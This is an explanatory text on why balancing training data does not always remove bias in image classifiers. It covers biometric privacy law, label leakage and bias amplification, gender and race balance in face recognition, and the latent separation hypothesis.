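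Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act excludes photographs, but measuring a face in a photograph can still fall under it. In *Rivera v. Google, Inc* (2017), the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois refused to dismiss a case about face templates that Google had made from users' photos. An engineer who collects portraits and only labels them therefore faces less legal risk than one who also stores facial measurements, as IBM did.

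People can sue without proving any injury beyond the violation itself, for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per intentional or reckless one. An August 2024 amendment limits each person to one recovery when the same organisation repeatedly collects the same identifier in the same way. It also allows electronic signatures on the release.

Microsoft and Amazon won largely because the Act does not apply to conduct outside Illinois, and their staff had not downloaded or used the faces there. The courts therefore never decided whether gathering Flickr portraits without a release was lawful. IBM's agreement to end its case also left that question open.

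Sony accepted no participants who lived in Illinois, Texas, Washington or California. Hutiri and Hoag give no reason, but the first three states have laws specifically on biometric data and California has a broad privacy law. The exclusion leaves out more than a quarter of the US population, in states where residents have some of the strongest rights over their facial data.

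## When balanced training data still gives a biased model

Balancing the cells of a training set usually helps. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) trained a network to tell handwritten digits below 5 from those above it. In the skewed training set, the colour of a noisy strip across the top of each picture usually indicated the answer. Balancing the data raised worst-group accuracy from 38.0% to 83.6% on this task, and from 31.4% to 67.4% on CelebA's blond-hair task.

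Even so, the balanced CelebA network averaged 83.9%, 16 points above its worst cell. With only about 100 test pictures per cell, chance alone would put the lowest of four equally accurate cells at about 80%, so most of the gap is real. Cell counts can't explain it. The pictures may contain other clues that go with the attribute, or one subgroup's pictures may be harder to classify or less useful for training.

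### Clues that nobody labelled

Suppose a training set shows equal numbers of men and women cooking, and some of the pictures also include unlabelled children. If children appear more often with women than with men across the whole set, a network that treats a child as a sign of cooking will label too many women as cooking, even though the cooking class is balanced.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, used this example to explain results on two image sets. COCO shows everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object, and imSitu shows people's activities. They measured leakage, which is how well a set of labels reveals whether the person in a picture is a man or a woman. They trained a small network, the attacker, to guess the person's sex from the labels alone. Leakage is the share of correct guesses on new pictures. Half of these pictures show men,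 so random guessing would give a leakage of 50%.

Dataset leakage uses the correct labels, and model leakage uses the classifier's outputs. The two are not directly comparable, because a classifier makes mistakes and even random mistakes would hide some of the information. The researchers therefore flipped correct labels at random until they were only as accurate as the classifier's, and measured their leakage again. Then

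bias amplification = model leakage − leakage of the randomly flipped labels

They balanced the data by discarding pictures until each label appeared about equally often with men and women.

| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pictures of men | 16,225 | 3,078 | 14,199 | 7,342 |
| Training pictures of women | 6,601 | 3,078 | 10,102 | 7,342 |
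| Dataset leakage | 67.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| Model leakage | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| Leakage of randomly flipped labels | 60.5% | 52.9% | 56.5% | 53.2% |
| Bias amplification, in points | 9.9 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |
| Mean average precision | 58.2 | 48.2 | 41.0 | 34.6 |

After balancing, the labels contained almost no information about a person's sex, but the classifier's outputs still contained some. On COCO, model leakage fell by seven points, about as much as the leakage of the flipped labels, so amplification stayed roughly the same. Its rise from 9.9 to 10.4 is smaller than the ±1.1 margin of error on model leakage.

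The ten-point fall in average precision on COCO is weaker evidence against balancing, because discarding pictures removed 73% of the training set and collecting new ones would have avoided that loss. The amplification figures may be somewhat too high. The attacker was given graded scores from the classifier but only yes-or-no labels from the dataset, and a score of 0.4 for "handbag" carries more information than a plain "no". This affects the original and balanced sets alike, so it doesn't explain why balancing failed to reduce amplification.

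One way to test for unlabelled clues is to hide the people. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues blacked out every person in the original COCO pictures, amplification fell only from 9.9 to 6.0. Most of the amplification therefore came from the surroundings, or possibly from the shape of the blacked-out area, which can still show a person's build or clothing.

Penalizing internal features from which a second network could predict the person's sex worked better. On the original COCO set, it reduced amplification to 4.6 and lowered average precision by only 1.9 points. But a similar penalty scored lower than ordinary training in the CelebA comparison described earlier, so the method needs testing on each new task.

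### The wrong attribute, or too few

A misleading clue can also stay unbalanced because the engineer balanced the attribute that showed the gap instead of the one that caused it. In the chest X-ray case that Alloula and colleagues copied for their earlier experiment, the misleading clues were chest drains and ECG wires, not the patient's sex. Other researchers confirmed this when they balanced the test X-rays for those objects and found that the classifier did equally well for men and women. This test needs extra labels only on the test images and requires no retraining.

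In the experiment, an ordinary network's accuracy differed by 6.4 points between the two groups defined by the second attribute, such as men and women. Balancing by class and that attribute left a gap of 7.4 points. Balancing by class and the attribute that was misleading the network reduced the gap to 3.2 points, and balancing by all three reduced it to 2.0. The gaps varied by two to four points between runs, so 7.4 can't be distinguished from 6.4, but the accuracies reported earlier for the worse-performing group show the same pattern. Balancing by the second attribute alone made overall performance worse than ordinary training in 10 of 16 experiments.

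An engineer who doesn't know which attribute is responsible for the bias might try to balance all of them, but the number of cells soon becomes unmanageable. Two sexes, four ethnic groups and three age bands make 24 subgroups, and with ten classes there are 240 cells. At 250 pictures per cell, the training set needs 60,000 pictures. Adding another attribute with two values doubles that to 120,000. Testing each of the original 240 cells to within about ±2 points would take another 240,000 pictures.

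Those totals assume that every picture lands in a cell that is short of pictures. An engineer who collects at random needs far more. If the rarest cell combines one sex (50% of pictures), an ethnic group (5%), an age band (20%) and one of the ten classes (10%), only one picture in 2,000 belongs there, so finding 250 takes about 500,000 pictures.

Real pictures differ in far more ways than these. *Compositional Attribute Imbalance in Vision Datasets* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes images by 20 attributes, such as colour, material and shape, which together have more than 300 possible values. Even with two values each, 20 attributes would give each class more than a million combinations, while ImageNet has 1.2 million training pictures across all 1,000 classes.

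Their alternative does not divide the data into cells. It ranks the values of each attribute by how common they are within a class, then adds up a picture's 20 ranks to get its rarity score. Training samples each picture with a probability proportional to its score raised to the power of 1.2. On ImageNet, a picture one standard deviation above the average score comes up about twice as often as a picture one standard deviation below it. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, this method raised overall accuracy by 0.3 to 2.8 points, depending on the network and the augmentation method. Such mild reweighting may suit many small imbalances, but it is far too weak to remove a 95–5 link between an attribute and a class.

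### When balancing is enough in theory

Schrouff and colleagues worked out conditions under which balancing the cells is enough. They divide what a picture shows into three parts. Some features depend on the class but not the attribute, such as an animal's shape. Others depend only on the attribute, such as snow or grass in the background. The rest depend on both, such as fur colour that varies with where the animal lives. A classifier trained on balanced data will be accurate and will not change when the link between class and attribute changes, provided that

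1. within each class, the class features (here, shape) don't vary with the attribute;
2. in the balanced data, the class features contain everything in the picture that helps predict the class, so that background and fur colour add nothing once the shape is known.

The coloured digits met both conditions, and balancing worked. Hidden correlated features, such as the children in the kitchen, break condition 2. Features that depend on both class and attribute also break it, as Schrouff and colleagues show with another version of the digits. In that version, the noise is red when the picture belongs to class A and the attribute is 0, and blue otherwise.

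| Cell | Share of the balanced set | Noise colour |
|---|---|---|
| Class A, attribute 0 | 25% | red |
| Class A, attribute 1 | 25% | blue |
| Class B, attribute 0 | 25% | blue |
| Class B, attribute 1 | 25% | blue |

The classes are the same size, and the colours that appear in each class are equally common. But every red picture belongs to class A, and two thirds of the blue ones belong to class B. A network that looks only at colour is right 75% of the time, so balancing has left a strong shortcut in place. The trained network scored 90.3% on pictures of this kind, but 67.2% on pictures in which class and colour were unrelated, and 0% on its worst combination of the two. The likely reason is that class B then appeared with red noise, which the network had seen only on class A.

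The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so balancing can still work on a task that doesn't meet them. They also apply to an ideal classifier, and a real network may fail on data that meets them because it has learned poor features.

An engineer rarely knows which condition fails, but Schrouff and colleagues show how to narrow it down. On CelebA, they first suspected poor features and started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Worst-group accuracy rose from 67.4% to 72.6%, but the accuracy gap between men and women within each class hardly changed. They then trained on the unbalanced data with a penalty that makes predictions independent of gender within each class. The penalty should help if the problem is features that mix class and attribute. If the problem is a hidden companion, the penalty would push the network towards relying on it, and accuracy in the worst cell would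 fall.

The worst-group accuracy of 14.6% is only suggestive evidence of a companion, because the figure varied by 17 points between runs and the companion was not identified.

### Unequal difficulty and unequal photographs

A gap between subgroups can also remain after balancing when no misleading clue is involved. The best evidence comes from face recognition. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), a review, describes a common assumption that accuracy is lower for women because training sets contain too many men.

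Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, trained 42 ResNet-50 models, covering every combination of seven mixes of men and women, two training sets and three loss functions. They set the match threshold to accept only one in 100,000 pairs of different people, then measured the share of same-person pairs accepted. With balanced training data, men scored higher in 22 of 24 comparisons. Women scored higher in one, and the other was a tie in a failed run.

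The table shows the best combination of loss function and training set. All mixes have the same number of people and the same number of photographs. MORPH contains photographs taken in controlled conditions, limited here to white people, and IJB-B contains celebrity pictures and video frames from the web.

| Women in the training set | Men, MORPH | Women, MORPH | Men, IJB-B | Women, IJB-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
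| 0% | 99.5% | 94.9% | 38.8% | 20.4% |
| 25% | 99.2% | 96.5% | 43.4% | 23.0% |
| 50% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 51.7% | 27.2% |
| 75% | 98.6% | 97.6% | 38.2% | 24.2% |
| 100% | 90.9% | 97.7% | 35.4% | 19.4% |

The accuracy gap between men and women was smallest on four test sets when the training data was 75% women. (The paper's abstract says that more men are needed, but its tables and conclusion show the opposite.) The smaller gap is a poor reason to choose that mix. On MORPH, going from 50% to 75% women raised women's accuracy by only 0.1 points and lowered men's by 0.6. On IJB-B, accuracy fell for both sexes, and the gap narrowed only because men's fell more.

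In the first and last rows, a network trained only on women missed 2.3% of women's matching pairs on MORPH, while one trained only on men missed 0.5% of men's. A shortage of women in the training set can't explain this gap, because the network tested on women was trained only on women. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that women were still harder to tell apart after controlling for makeup, hair over the forehead, pose and expression, so the cause remains unclear.

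Balancing helped in some of these experiments. With the simplest loss function, discarding men until there were as many women as men raised accuracy for both sexes on every test set. With one training set, accuracy for women on the African American part of MORPH rose from 70.1% to 84.8%. But with the best combination, accuracy for women was slightly higher in three of four tests when the researchers kept all the men, who outnumbered the women 2.6 to 1.

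#### Race and the quality of the pictures

Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) asked the same question about race in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*. They took 5,000 people from BUPT, with 18 photographs of each, and tried 89 mixtures of the dataset's four racial categories. They tested whether the models could tell if two pictures showed the same person, using 6,000 pairs per category.

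| Training people by category | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% each | 71.7% | 71.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 13.5 |
| 30% African, 23.3% each of the others | 73.0% | 71.8% | 79.3% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 8.2 |

Equal shares clearly didn't give equal accuracy, since the best and worst categories were nine points apart. The evidence that 30% African faces is a better mixture is much weaker. Among the 22 other mixtures closest to equal shares, 21 had a lower variance than the equal one, and their average variance was 11.4. Even giving 30% to Caucasian faces, which already had the highest accuracy, lowered the variance to 11.4. The balanced run's variance was therefore probably high by chance, and the best of many mixtures will look better than it is.

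Gwilliam and colleagues trained networks on one category of faces at a time. On Asian test pairs, the network trained on Asian faces scored 71.8%, the one trained on African faces scored 75.0%, and the one trained on Caucasian faces scored 76.4%. The Asian test faces therefore can't be the main problem, and the Asian training pictures seem to be less useful. When training on other subgroups' pictures gives better results for a subgroup than training on its own, an engineer should inspect that subgroup's pictures before collecting more from the same source.

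#### People and pictures per person

A face dataset can be balanced in the number of people or in the number of pictures of each person. In *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification*, Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues (2022) varied the two separately, using CelebA and several kinds of network. The task was to match the person in a test picture to someone in a gallery of known people.

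When the training set had equal numbers of men and women and equal numbers of pictures of each, the error rate for women was 1.5 to 1.75 times that for men. The gap closed when men made up about 10% of the people, or when their pictures made up about 20% of the total. As in the study of MORPH and IJB-B, it closed mostly because accuracy fell for men, with little gain for women. In one small network, cutting men from 50% to 10% of the people lowered their accuracy from 96.1% to 94.1%, while women's accuracy went from 94.0% to 93.9%.

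The number of pictures per person matters most when training draws every person equally often, a common form of oversampling. In two of the experiments, a ResNet-152 trained on 14,000 pictures of women and 56,000 of men. Accuracy on women was 88.6% when their pictures came from 793 women, with about 18 each, and 75.3% when they came from 3,967 women, with 3.5 each. In the second case, drawing each woman as often as each man meant repeating her few pictures many times. Networks trained without this oversampling were less sensitive to the number of pictures per person. An engineer planning to photograph more people should therefore take several pictures of each.

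The gallery can also hide a bias. When it contains few women, there are fewer people to confuse each woman with, so women look easier to recognise. A ResNet-152 trained on 90% men had an error rate for women 2.6 times that for men on a balanced test set, but only 1.5 times on a test set that was also 90% men. Randomly splitting an unbalanced collection produces a test set with the same imbalance, so Cherepanova and colleagues warn against using such a split to audit bias.

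They also tested untrained networks with random weights. On a balanced gallery, these still recognised men more accurately than women. That difference can't come from training data, so testing an untrained network is a quick way to check whether some of a gap comes from the test pictures or the network's design.

### Subgroups whose balance does not matter

Sometimes balancing does little because a subgroup's performance hardly depends on its share of the training set. Alloula, Jones and colleagues measured this dependence for many attributes in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025, since revised). They trained a starting network on a random part of each dataset, then trained it further on new sets in which one subgroup's share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, keeping the total number of examples fixed. They fitted a straight line to each subgroup's results and averaged the two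 slopes.

The table gives the slopes for two of the datasets. Each slope is the change in balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) when a subgroup's share goes from 0% to 100%.

| Attribute | Chest X-rays | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | +0.4 points | +5.8 points |
| Age | +0.9 | +4.9 |
| White or non-white | −0.3 | |
| Portable or fixed scanner | +2.6 | |
| Frontal or side view | +3.4 | |
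| Source of the pictures | | +12.9 |
| Random split | 0.0 | −1.0 |

An attribute can matter on one task and not on another. On the chest X-rays, training further on men alone or women alone barely changed the model's performance on either sex. Alloula and colleagues tested three common explanations for why a subgroup gains from a larger share of the data: it was rare in the first training set, the starting network did badly on it, or its classes were unequal in size. Some predicted the slopes well in a dataset of online comments, but none did so across all the datasets.

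#### The latent separation hypothesis

Their own explanation, the latent separation hypothesis, concerns the features that a network computes before its last layer, called its latent representation. If two subgroups' pictures of the same class have similar features, the last layer can learn from either subgroup and apply the result to both. If the features are far apart, it needs examples from each.

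They measure the separation by the total variation distance between the two subgroups' features, using all pictures of one class. This distance is the largest difference, over all regions of feature space, between the share of one subgroup that falls in the region and the share of the other. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

Suppose this distance is at most ε in every class, and an engineer trains two last layers on the same features with different allocations. For each last layer, accuracy on a subgroup's pictures of one class is within ε of its accuracy on all pictures of that class. Its balanced accuracy on the subgroup is therefore within ε of its balanced accuracy overall. Going from one last layer to the other uses this step twice, so

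change in subgroup accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by half a point, no subgroup's accuracy can change by more than 4.5 points. The same steps work for plain accuracy only if both subgroups have the same class proportions.

The bound guarantees that allocation is unimportant when the separation is small, but it doesn't show that allocation matters when the separation is large. It is also often too loose to be useful. At a separation of 0.17, for example, it allows changes of 34 points.

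In one experiment, a small network learned to tell even digits from odd ones. Its features separated digits below 5 from higher ones about twice as much as they separated red digits from green ones. Accuracy on low or high digits fell sharply when their share of the training set was small, but reducing the share of red or green digits made hardly any difference. The groups were equal in size, class mix and starting accuracy, so none of the usual explanations could account for the different results.

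On the real datasets, accuracy also depended more on a subgroup's share of the training data when the subgroups were more separated, whether the researchers retrained the whole network or trained it from scratch. A penalty during the first training reduced the separation by 13% and the accuracy slope from 0.01 to 0.00. This supports a causal link between separation and dependence on share, though the slope was already tiny.

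#### Balancing X-rays by view instead of sex

The most practical test used two large radiology networks, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each trained by others on more than a million images. Alloula and colleagues first measured the separations, then used them to predict the results. Imaging attributes, such as the view and the type of scanner, separated the X-rays most, followed by age, ethnicity and sex.

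As predicted, balancing the new training data by sex or ethnicity had little effect, while balancing by view or procedure raised average subgroup accuracy slightly. The paper reports this gain as about three points in its text and two in a figure.

Alloula and colleagues couldn't get the same kind of forecast from Rolf and colleagues' scaling formula, although it should be able to give one. The original fitting procedure gave constants with very large errors, such as τ = 3,137 ± 13,746 for women's chest X-rays. Performance on some subgroups didn't improve as their share grew, so there was no curve for the formula to fit. Alloula and colleagues therefore used straight lines, which can show whether a subgroup's share matters but not which share is best.

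Straight-line fits also understate the effect of a subgroup being almost absent. The slopes near 0% and 100% were about twice as steep as the average, and Cherepanova and colleagues likewise found the largest losses when one sex was missing. The first few hundred pictures of a missing subgroup may therefore be worth collecting even when collecting enough for full balance isn't.

An engineer with a pretrained network can run the separation test before collecting more data. The engineer extracts features from a few hundred labelled pictures per subgroup, measures how far apart the subgroups are within each class, and compares the result with a random split of the same size. The random split is needed because small samples make any two groups look more separated than they are. A small distance between "white" and "non-white" patients could still hide a large one for a particular ethnic group.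 The test also addresses only a subgroup's share of the whole training set, so it can't rule out a misleading link between the attribute and a class.
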